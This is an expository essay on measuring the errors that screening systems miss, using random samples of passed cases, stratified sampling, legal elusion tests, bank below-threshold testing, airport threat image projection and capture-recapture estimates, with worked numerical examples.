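Auditors can rely on complaints to catch one kind of error if the people it hurts reliably report it. Shavell (2010) explains the appeals process this way. Litigants who lose are likely to know about possible legal errors, so letting them appeal directs the higher court's attention to the cases that need it. Similarly, when a bank wrongly blocks a card payment, most customers notice at the till and call, so its auditors can concentrate on the fraudulent payments it let through. This works only if people know about the mistake, can easily complain and get a fair hearing, so it fails for a school missing from a no-strike list.

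A one-sided check can also be enough when other evidence puts an upper limit on the error it doesn't look for. For example, Anthropic's second-generation classifiers have a block rate of 0.05%, so their rate of wrongful blocks can't be higher than that. Someone who considers that limit acceptable, and has checked groups such as biologists separately, can spend the rest of the budget looking for misses.

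Finally, the unseen error may make no difference to the decision. Suppose the operator of the example filter can only keep it or switch it off. The messages it misses get through either way, so their number is irrelevant. If a false positive does 20 units of harm and a miss does one, the filter prevents 1,800 units by catching 1,800 messages and causes 4,000 by blocking 200 harmless ones, so the operator should switch it off. If a miss does 20 units of harm and a false positive does one, the filter prevents 36,000 units and causes 200, so the operator should keep it. The number of misses becomes relevant if the operator can also buy a better filter or move the threshold.

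### The privacy of people nobody suspects

Privacy is a stronger objection to checking passed cases than cost, because a bigger budget doesn't remove it. Temporary EU rules allowed online services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. When the European Commission reviewed the rules, it had to consider whether better technology was reducing "errors (false positives)", but there was no matching requirement for missed material. To find that material, somebody would have had to search private messages that no scanner had flagged.

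The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faced the same problem with tax returns. For about 30 years it audited random samples of taxpayers, checking every line of their returns. By 1993, IRS officials worried that these audits cost too much, took too long and intruded on honest taxpayers, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress (GAO 1993). In October 1995, under pressure over the budget and the burden on taxpayers, the IRS indefinitely postponed a new round of about 153,000 audits.

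People still object to random audits. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, says that people chosen for them serve as "guinea pigs" even if they have done nothing wrong. They lose time and may also have to pay an adviser, suffer emotionally or lose their reputation. Participants in a 1995 congressional hearing discussed compensating them.

GAO's *Tax Compliance* replies that random audits can reduce the total burden, because the IRS uses the results to avoid auditing other honest taxpayers. The IRS used the random audits to build formulas that score every return by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996), the IRS credits these scores with cutting the share of audits that changed nothing from over 46% in 1969 to about 15% in 1992, although other changes over those 23 years may have contributed.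 The reply is strong but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the people who go through random audits are mostly not the ones spared an audit later.

When the IRS stopped its random audits, it lost its means of measuring how accurately people reported their taxes. In 2001 its latest measure still came from 1988 returns, according to GAO's *Measuring Voluntary Compliance*. It later resumed random audits under a new programme. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that the IRS now conducts fewer ordinary audits and increasingly uses AI to choose them. Audits of people earning at least $10 million fell by two thirds between fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Random audits may matter more now, because targeted audits can't show whom the software wrongly leaves alone.

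### Smaller samples, consent and synthetic cases

Reading a small random sample of passed messages can show whether a filter makes many misses or few. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen messages out of a million that passed will find about 20 misses if the filter made 20,000, and probably none if it made 200. A sample of this size won't reliably distinguish 200 misses from 500, and reviewers will learn little from it about small groups of users.

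How the sample is reduced also matters. GAO estimated that the IRS could drop up to 119,000 of the 153,000 planned audits by covering fewer types of return, accepting less precise results and excluding taxpayers who looked compliant to IRS auditors. All of these options lose detail, such as estimates for local offices, but excluding taxpayers who look compliant also removes the cases where the IRS is most likely to have overlooked something. Another option is to track compliance with ordinary audits, but these are one-directional because the IRS selects taxpayers it already suspects.

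Asking for consent respects people's choices but changes who is in the sample. Suppose half of all users agree to let reviewers read their messages, and the filter missed 100 harmful messages from that half and 1,000 from the other. Reviewers who assumed the two halves were alike would estimate 200 misses in total instead of 1,100. Paying people might persuade more of them to agree, but those with something to hide would still have the most reason to refuse.

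Testers can avoid reading anyone's messages by writing synthetic cases themselves. But these cases, like the test attacks on safety classifiers, don't come from real use, so they can't show how many harmful messages real people send.

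## Sampling the cases that were passed

Auditors can measure both kinds of error in a system by drawing one random sample from the flagged cases and another from the passed ones. Misses are often so rare among passed cases that the second sample has to be large.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no amount of work on the flagged cases can replace a sample of the passed cases.

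### The procedure

1. Choose the version of the system, the population and the period, such as every message sent in March. Take the list of messages from a source that doesn't depend on the filter, because a harmful message that never reached the filter also got through. Decide the sample sizes and the calculations now too.
2. Divide the messages into flagged and passed, and count each group.
3. Draw a random sample from each group at a known rate. If there are few flagged messages, read them all.
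4. Mix the samples together and have reviewers judge each message without seeing what the filter decided.
5. Weight each message by the number it stands for.
6. Report the share of harmful messages missed and the share of harmless ones flagged, each with an interval.

If the operator adjusts the filter to catch the misses found in a sample and then measures the new filter on the same sample, it will look better than it is, because the operator fitted it to those examples. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow operators to use old samples to improve a system, but require a fresh sample to certify the result.

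Blind review matters for a similar reason. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that a recall estimate is meaningful only if the people judging the cases work independently of the process under test.

For the filter with 1,200 misses, auditors read all 2,000 flagged messages and a sample of 10,000 of the 998,000 passed ones. They find 12 harmful messages in the sample. Each sampled message represents 99.8 passed messages, so the auditors estimate 1,198 misses.

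| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1,198 | about 620 to 2,090 |
| Recall | 60% | 46% to 74% |
| Share of harmful messages missed | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| False-positive rate | 0.02% | 0.02% at both ends |

The false-positive rate is almost exact because the auditors read every flagged message, and adding or subtracting a thousand misses would barely change the number of harmless messages. Recall remains uncertain even after the auditors read 10,000 messages, because the estimate depends on only the 12 misses they found.

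These figures also assume that the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly call one harmless message in 1,000 harmful, they will add about ten false finds to the 12 real ones, and estimated recall will drop to 45%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. The second reviewer should also check some messages that the first judged harmless, or the recheck will itself be one-directional.

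### When the sample contains no misses

Even if the auditors read 3,000 passed messages and find nothing harmful, the filter may still have missed hundreds. Under the rule of three, if none of n randomly chosen cases has some property, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all the cases have it. Here that limit is 0.1%, or 998 of the passed messages. With 1,800 caught, recall could be as low as 1,800/2,798, or 64%.

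The three comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the passed messages is harmful, the chance that one random message is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

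Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that caused a patient to die or lose a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series and 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

For the message filter, finding nothing harmful would support these claims:

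| Passed messages read, none harmful | Upper limit on misses | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2,994 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 998 | 64% |
| 15,000 | 200 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 95% |

A claim of 90% recall therefore requires reading about 15,000 messages and finding nothing. The number depends on how sure the auditors want to be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. At 90% confidence the three becomes 2.3, and about 11,500 messages would be enough.

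This test is hard to pass. A filter with exactly 200 misses has 90% recall, but a sample of 15,000 would contain three of them on average, and it would contain none only 5% of the time. For a four-in-five chance of passing, a filter could have only about 15 misses, which is a recall above 99%. Finding one harmful message among the 15,000 would raise the upper limit to about 316 misses and lower the guaranteed recall to 85%. Auditors who expect some misses should plan a larger sample from the start. They shouldn't keep reading until the figure looks good, unless they have chosen in advance a statistical method that allows for this.

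Cleverer sampling can't avoid most of this work if the auditors want a guarantee that holds wherever the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, to rule out m misses among N passed cases when there are actually none, auditors must read on the order of N/m passed cases. This holds even if they read every flagged case and choose each passed case based on what they have already found. For 200 misses among 998,000 messages, N/m is about 5,000, and the rule of three gives a sample size three times that. A plain random sample is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

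### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Auditors can do better when they know something about where the misses are. A message that scores just below the threshold is usually more likely to be harmful than one that scores far below it. The auditors can divide the passed messages into groups by score, which statisticians call strata, and read a larger share of the riskier ones. In this made-up example they again read 10,000:

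| Score | Passed messages | Read | Harmful ones found | Each find counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 86 | 10 | 860 |
| Middle | 178,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 59.3 | 178 |
| Low | 800,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 998,000 | 10,000 | 90 | | 1,198 |

The estimate is the same as before but more precise. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, is about 208 misses instead of 344. A plain random sample would need about 27,000 messages to be as precise.

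Someone who ignored the weights would see 90 harmful messages in 10,000, conclude that the filter had missed almost 9,000, and report a recall of 17% instead of 60%.

Weighting works because it cancels the unequal chances of selection. A low-scoring harmful message has a 1 in 160 chance of being sampled. It adds 160 to the estimate if the auditors read it and nothing if they don't, so on average it adds exactly one. Scores that predict harm badly waste the auditors' time but don't bias the estimate, provided every passed message has a known chance of selection above zero.

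Half the reading in the example went to low-scoring messages, where the auditors found only one miss. This looks wasteful, but the stratum is so large that a small change in its miss rate makes a big difference to the total. A standard rule called Neyman allocation divides the reading in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the size of a stratum and p is its share of harmful messages. For the example it suggests about 1,900, 2,700 and 5,400 messages, close to the numbers in the table. But the rule needs the miss rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so auditors have to guess them or run a small pilot first.

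Sampling even fewer messages from the low-scoring stratum, though tempting, could hide a large group of misses. Suppose the auditors read only 200 of those 800,000 messages, and the filter has given low scores to 4,000 scams in a language it handles badly. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of those scams. The auditors would then estimate about 1,040 misses and a recall of 63%, when the filter had missed about 5,040 scams and its recall was 26%.

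Each scam found in the sample would add 4,000 to the estimate. Such estimates are right on average over many audits, but any one of them could be far off. The usual formula for the margin of error makes this worse because it treats a stratum with no finds as having no uncertainty. The rule of three gives a more realistic result, that the stratum could contain as many as 12,000 misses. Reading 5,000 low-scoring messages would have turned up about 25 of the scams.

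### A test on health records

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested this kind of sampling on algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. To check an algorithm's result for a patient, a clinician has to read the patient's chart. Because this is slow, researchers often read the charts of all the flagged patients but few or none of the others.

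The team simulated groups of 3,000 patients whose true condition they knew. They set up 162 scenarios by varying how common the disease was, how accurate the algorithm was, how its misses were distributed, and how many charts of passed patients the reviewers read (150, 275 or 400). They ran each scenario 2,000 times. In every run, reviewers saw all the flagged patients and a random sample of the passed ones, and the team analysed the results with and without weights.

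| Average error, in percentage points | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 12.9 too high | 0.5 too high |
| False-positive rate | 38.1 too high | almost none |
| Accuracy | 21.6 too low | almost none |

Precision was correct either way, because the reviewers saw every flagged patient. Recall still has a small error because it is a ratio. The weighted number of misses is right on average, but the result of dividing by an uncertain number isn't exactly right on average.

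The weighted estimates were still imprecise. Their 95% intervals for recall contained the true value about 96% of the time, but they were 23 points wide on average.

Using risk scores to choose some of the charts to read helped much less than in the message example. Even when the scores strongly predicted where the misses were, the typical error in the estimates shrank by only about 4%. One reason is that the message example generously assumes misses are over 200 times as common just below the threshold as among the low scores. Tang and colleagues also had few charts to allocate, and used some of them in a pilot to find out where the misses were.

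They then tried the method on records from breast cancer patients at Duke University's hospitals, using an algorithm that looks for signs that the cancer has returned. Reviewers had read every chart, so the team knew the algorithm's true recall and could draw repeated samples to see how close each estimate came. For cancers that returned within three years, recall was 63%. With samples of 125 patients the algorithm had passed, the average estimate was about 66%, but individual estimates mostly ranged from 45% to 87%. The algorithm had missed about 40 patients, and a typical sample included two of them. Using risk scores to choose which charts to read did not consistently improve the estimates.

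The simulations also included a version in which reviewers did not keep to the known sampling rate. Their odds of picking a chart were 1.2 times as high if the patient had the disease, and even this small bias lowered the estimates of recall and made the intervals less reliable.

### Elusion tests in legal disputes

Lawyers have sampled discarded documents for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side has requested. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers read from the top and stop when they are finding little that is relevant. They leave the rest, known as the discard pile or null set, unread.

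In an elusion test, the lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile to estimate how many relevant documents the review missed. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, part of the manual for a widely used review program, describes the elusion rate as the "error rate of the discard pile".

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. The 3,000 messages with no finds put the filter's elusion rate below about 0.1%, but its recall could still be 64%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.06% to 0.81%, a range of less than one percentage point, but the interval for recall runs from 83% to 99%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises describing a sample by its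 margin of error because this suggests that the same margin applies to recall.

An elusion test can also miss errors by the human reviewers. If a reviewer reads a relevant document and marks it irrelevant, the other side will never see it, but it isn't in the discard pile either. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much this could matter with an invented collection of 5 million documents:

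| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Really relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column. It assumes that all 250,000 documents marked relevant were marked correctly, adds the 80,000 relevant documents in that column, and gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Most of the misses in this example were documents that a person had read and rejected.

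Something similar happened in a real comparison by the law firm Redgrave. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the firm reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt twice, once with generative AI and once with older ranking software and a team of 24 people. An elusion test put the older method's recall at 100%, because the sample from the discard pile contained nothing relevant. But when an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how either review had treated each document, the older method's recall was 64%. The AI review found 88% of the relevant documents.

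*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared elusion tests with samples from all the groups of documents in an Irish lawsuit. ACEDS lists five results from that study in which the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst, it gave 91% instead of 55%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, who usually want the fuller test, and he may have picked the most striking results. But Relativity, which makes the software, also recommends in *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* that users who are unsure choose a test that samples all the documents, and says that this takes about the same effort near the end of a review. According to ACEDS, judges in two large US cases, about assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, have also refused to accept elusion tests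 alone.

### Below-the-line testing in banks

Banks use software to look for money laundering. Each rule in the software raises an alert when activity of a particular kind, such as a run of large cash deposits, passes a threshold. Investigators then decide whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. To check a threshold, a bank can have investigators examine some of the activity just beneath it, which the industry calls below-the-line or below-threshold testing.

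The test is an efficient way to find out whether a threshold is too high. If investigators find almost nothing suspicious just below the threshold, lowering it would mostly create extra work. If they find a lot, the bank is missing cases it could easily catch.

U.S. Bank found many suspicious transactions among those that had not triggered an alert. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, says the bank limited the number of alerts to what its staff, about 30 investigators in 2012, could handle. From 2007, the bank tested transactions below the alert limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that half of the transactions tested over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*,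 says the tests regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. When it later reviewed six months of past activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. In 2018 its parent company agreed to pay a $528 million penalty, and the bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million.

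Even while it was running, the test could not have measured the bank's recall. The 50% figure applies only to activity just below the limits, where suspicious transactions should be most common, so nobody could apply it to all the transactions that raised no alert. The sample also left out several kinds of miss altogether:

- Activity that scored far below the threshold never entered the sample, so the test would not have found launderers whose transactions looked ordinary to the software.
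- If an account had raised an alert in the past 90 days, the software raised no new one, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. That activity could have been well above the threshold.
- Some transactions never reached the software. Until July 2014, people who weren't customers could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches, and the software didn't monitor those transfers. FinCEN says the bank's failure to monitor Western Union transactions at its branches left over $12 million in suspicious transactions unreported in the six months it re-examined.

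OpenExamPrep's *Scenario Coverage and Threshold Setting* (2026), a study guide for compliance staff, uses the term "coverage gap" to mean that no rule checks for a particular kind of money laundering. Moving a threshold can't close such a gap, because no threshold applies to that kind of laundering.

A random sample from the bank's full payment records could include any of these cases, but it would need to be very large. If one payment in 10,000 were suspicious, investigators who examined 3,000 random payments would have about a three in four chance of finding no suspicious ones.

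## Planted cases and independent detectors

Random sampling is impractical when the cases an auditor is looking for are extremely rare. Suppose one airport bag in 100,000 contains a weapon and X-ray screeners catch four out of five of them. About two in every million passed bags would contain a missed weapon, so inspectors who opened 10,000 random passed bags would have a 98% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, they could conclude only that at most 30 in 100,000 passed bags contain a weapon, which is 30 times the rate at which passengers actually carry them.

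A language model can check far more cases than people can, but its false alarms may outnumber the rare cases it is looking for. If one passed message in 10,000 is harmful, and the model recognises 90% of harmful messages but wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, it will flag about 11 messages per 10,000, about ten of them false alarms. An auditor can subtract the expected false alarms, but people must first check many harmless messages to measure such a small false-positive rate precisely, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains.

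Auditors can also plant known cases, compare two independent searches, or consult records that somebody else keeps. These methods cost less than a very large random sample, but they rely on assumptions that a random sample doesn't require.

### Planting known cases

The auditor collects known harmful examples, slips them into the normal flow of work at random times, and counts how many the system catches. The examples must look like ordinary cases to the system and its staff, and the auditor must remove them before they do any damage.

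Suppose auditors plant 500 harmful messages and the filter flags 450. Its recall on planted messages is 90%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 92%. If its recall r on real messages is the same, then

misses = harmful messages caught × (1 − r) / r.

A filter that caught 1,800 real harmful messages would have missed about 200, and this estimate doesn't require anyone to read the messages it passed. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between planted and real messages. If recall on real messages is 60%, the filter missed 1,200, and planting more messages of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

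### Threat images in airport X-rays

Many airports plant cases using threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener raises the alarm on a bag with no planted image, staff inspect the bag further.

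In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of those tests, and the odds of finding it rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images.

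The scores therefore help identify weaker screeners, but they don't show what share of real weapons an airport catches. The hit rate on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and said it replaced at least 10% of the images a year.

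The mix of planted items matters as well. At least 60% of the library images were bombs, while in covert tests the odds of finding a knife were only about half those of finding a gun. If screeners catch a share r₁ of bombs, r₂ of guns and r₃ of knives, their overall recall is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃,

where the w's are the shares of each type among real threats. Nobody knows what those shares are, so it is safer to report the hit rate for each type separately.

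Some planted images also look fake. Screeners rated 600 of them for the 2022 study and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers found that screeners more easily spotted threats that were poorly aligned with the other items in the bag. They estimate that without these images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This flaw has only a small effect, but the estimate doesn't cover weapons unlike any in the library.

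Threat image projection is also one-directional in its usual form. It records only hits and misses on planted threats, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Airports can count false alarms separately, because staff inspect the flagged bags. Some systems insert images of entire bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure both errors, as matched harmful and harmless prompts do for AI models.

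### How rarity affects attention

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target but doesn't consistently reduce their ability to distinguish targets from other things.

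A test in which half the bags contain weapons would make screeners look better at finding weapons than they are on the job. Planting a few threats among real bags is more realistic, because screeners see planted and real threats in the same stream of bags.

Planting cases also changes what people notice. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes and added planted targets with feedback. In one experiment, this raised detection of the unplanted targets from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for both T and O, but some were given planted targets of only one letter. Those students improved only at finding that letter.

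If screeners respond in the same way, an airport that plants only images of guns and bombs could raise its hit rate for those weapons, planted or real, without getting better at finding other threats. The evidence is indirect because it comes from students looking for letters, not trained screeners. The hit rate is also measured while images are being planted, and screeners might miss more real threats if the airport stopped planting them.

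### Estimating a total from two searches

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two detectors that search the same cases. Suppose detector A finds 60 harmful messages, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same:

| | B found | B missed |
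|---|---|---|
| A found | 30 | 30 |
| A missed | 20 | ? |

B found 30 of A's 60 messages, or half. If B is equally good at finding the messages that A missed, its 50 finds are half of the total, so there are 100 harmful messages. The detectors found 80 between them, and both missed the other 20. With n₁ and n₂ for the numbers each detector found and m for the overlap,

estimated total = n₁n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

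Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. It gives 99, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 115, so the number of messages that both detectors missed may be as low as four or as high as 35.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions: the set of cases does not change between searches, every case has the same chance of being found, the searches are independent, and cases are matched correctly between the two lists.

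### When both detectors find the easy cases

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence to mean that one searcher's finding an item doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. Detectors can satisfy that definition and still give a badly wrong estimate, if some cases are easier to find than others. Suppose each detector independently finds 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones:

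| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by B | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by both, on average | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |

The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. The detectors found 59 cases between them, so the estimate implies that they missed two. They actually missed 41. The large overlap consists almost entirely of easy cases, so it makes both detectors look more thorough than they are.

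Auditors who can tell easy cases from hard ones can estimate each group separately, which here gives the correct 50 and 50. But the estimate for the hard group would be extremely unstable, because the expected overlap is half a case. Cases that neither detector can find at all don't appear in any of the counts, so no calculation will recover them.

Other problems make the estimate too high. Two detectors that specialise in different languages will find few of the same errors, even if each misses nothing in its own language. False alarms also inflate the total, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) show in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They used text searches to count links between files in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and compared the results with a complete index. Only 82% of one search's matches were real, and the estimate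 was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.82). Reviewers should therefore confirm every find before calculating a total.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people inspect it. Takamatsu and colleagues describe experiments by Briand and colleagues, who put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents to check the estimates. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates are substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet.

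### Actions missing from AI agents' logs

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents' logs, which can lose records when equipment fails. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the programs that collect two of the logs. A separate ledger kept the true number of actions, between 316 and 353 per run. On average, 6.8% of the actions left no trace in any log or in the system's final state.

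The main estimate treated the two logs as a single source and compared them with the final state, which shows the changes that nobody later undid or overwrote. A second estimate compared the two logs with each other.

| Sources compared | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the true number |
|---|---|
| Both logs together, against the final state | 269 of 277 |
| One log against the other | 10 of 277 |

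The same outage hit both logs, so they lost many of the same actions, and the estimate from the logs alone was 54 actions too low on average. The final state worked as a second source because it misses actions for a different reason.

Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, most of them linked to the laptop sleeping or running on battery. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under 90%. The experiment used only one set-up, and nobody tried to tamper with the logs.

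The estimate doesn't show when its assumptions fail. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though they were hardly wider than before. Auditors therefore have to learn how each source collects its records and what could make two of them fail together.

Researchers who count deaths also struggle to find independent sources. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, Carter, Williams and colleagues (2011) found that civil and health records depended on each other, so for their two-source estimate they merged these records and compared the result with church records. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that two of its lists drew on social media. A death that nobody posted about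 could easily be missing from both.

### Checking against outside sources

Sometimes another organisation has already recorded the cases that a system should have caught. Auditors can compare a tax register with property records, a no-strike list with recent maps, or a screening programme's negative results with later diagnoses. They should match individual entries where possible, because totals can agree even when the lists don't. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) compares official registries of rooftop solar panels with panels detected in remote-sensing images. As its title suggests, a registry can be consistent at the national level and still be incomplete locally. The paper also corrects for errors in the detections, since a panel that the images don't show may still exist.

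An outside source may help with only one kind of error. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that some people argue the official death toll in Gaza omits people missing under rubble, while others argue that the health ministry inflates it. Recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting, but that doesn't show how many deaths the toll leaves out.

People harmed by a miss can also report it, if they have somewhere to do so. Organisations usually let people appeal against a block or a denial, and they need an equally visible way for people to report misses. A messaging service could add a button for reporting harmful messages that got through. A screening programme could tell people with clear results how to report a later diagnosis, and an army could let schools and clinics ask whether it has their location. Reports should include what happened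 and when, so that staff can find the original decision and learn why the system passed the case.

These reports give a count of confirmed misses, not a miss rate, because nobody knows how many misses people saw but didn't report. They also can't serve as the second search in a capture-recapture estimate if the filter blocks messages before anyone sees them. Users can report only what got through, so the two searches have no messages in common and the formula divides by zero. An operator can instead run a new filter without letting it block anything and count how many of the reported messages it would have flagged. The result is the new filter's recall on messages that people report, which may be more obvious than the ones they don't.

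Some misses will escape all of these checks. A new kind of fraud may resemble nothing in the planted set, get past both detectors, appear in no outside record and leave its victims unaware that they lost anything. A random sample could include it, but the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

### A two-sided audit report

An auditor can put the results of all these checks on one page. This example uses the filter that scanned a million messages, with the random sample described earlier and invented results for the other checks:

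| Entry | Result | How the auditors measured it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1,000,000 messages sent in March | Message records kept separately from the filter | |
| Flags that were wrong | 10% | Read all 2,000 flagged messages | No sampling error |
| **Harmless messages flagged** | **0.02%** | Divided the 200 wrong flags by the estimated number of harmless messages | 0.02% at both ends |
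| **Harmful messages missed** | **40%** | Read 10,000 random passed messages and found 12 harmful ones | 26% to 54% |
| Planted messages missed | 10% | Planted 500 known scams, not counted above | 8% to 13% |
| Misses according to a second detector | 25% | The second detector found 1,000 harmful messages, of which the filter had flagged 750 | 22% to 28% |
| Misses reported by users | 40 | Confirmed each report; 25 were of a type not in the planted set | No rate available |
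| Undecided | 6 of the 10,000 sampled | Two reviewers disagreed | If all 6 were harmful, the filter missed 50% |
| **Not measured** | Messages in languages the reviewers don't read; error rates for small groups of users; harm that isn't visible in the message | No suitable reviewers, too few cases, no follow-up of recipients | Unknown |

The three estimates of the miss rate disagree, and averaging them would be a mistake. The planted scams were probably easier to catch than real harmful messages, and the second detector probably finds many of the same easy messages as the filter. Both methods therefore probably understate the miss rate, so the main figure should come from the random sample, even though its interval is the widest.

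The undecided cases need their own entry because they can change the result considerably. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that at least 27.3% of the 1,047 answers in a medical test set were probably wrong, close to the 26.6% that an earlier audit had found. But the AI models that rechecked the answers couldn't reach sufficient agreement on 160 of them, and if all of those were wrong too, the share would be about 43%.
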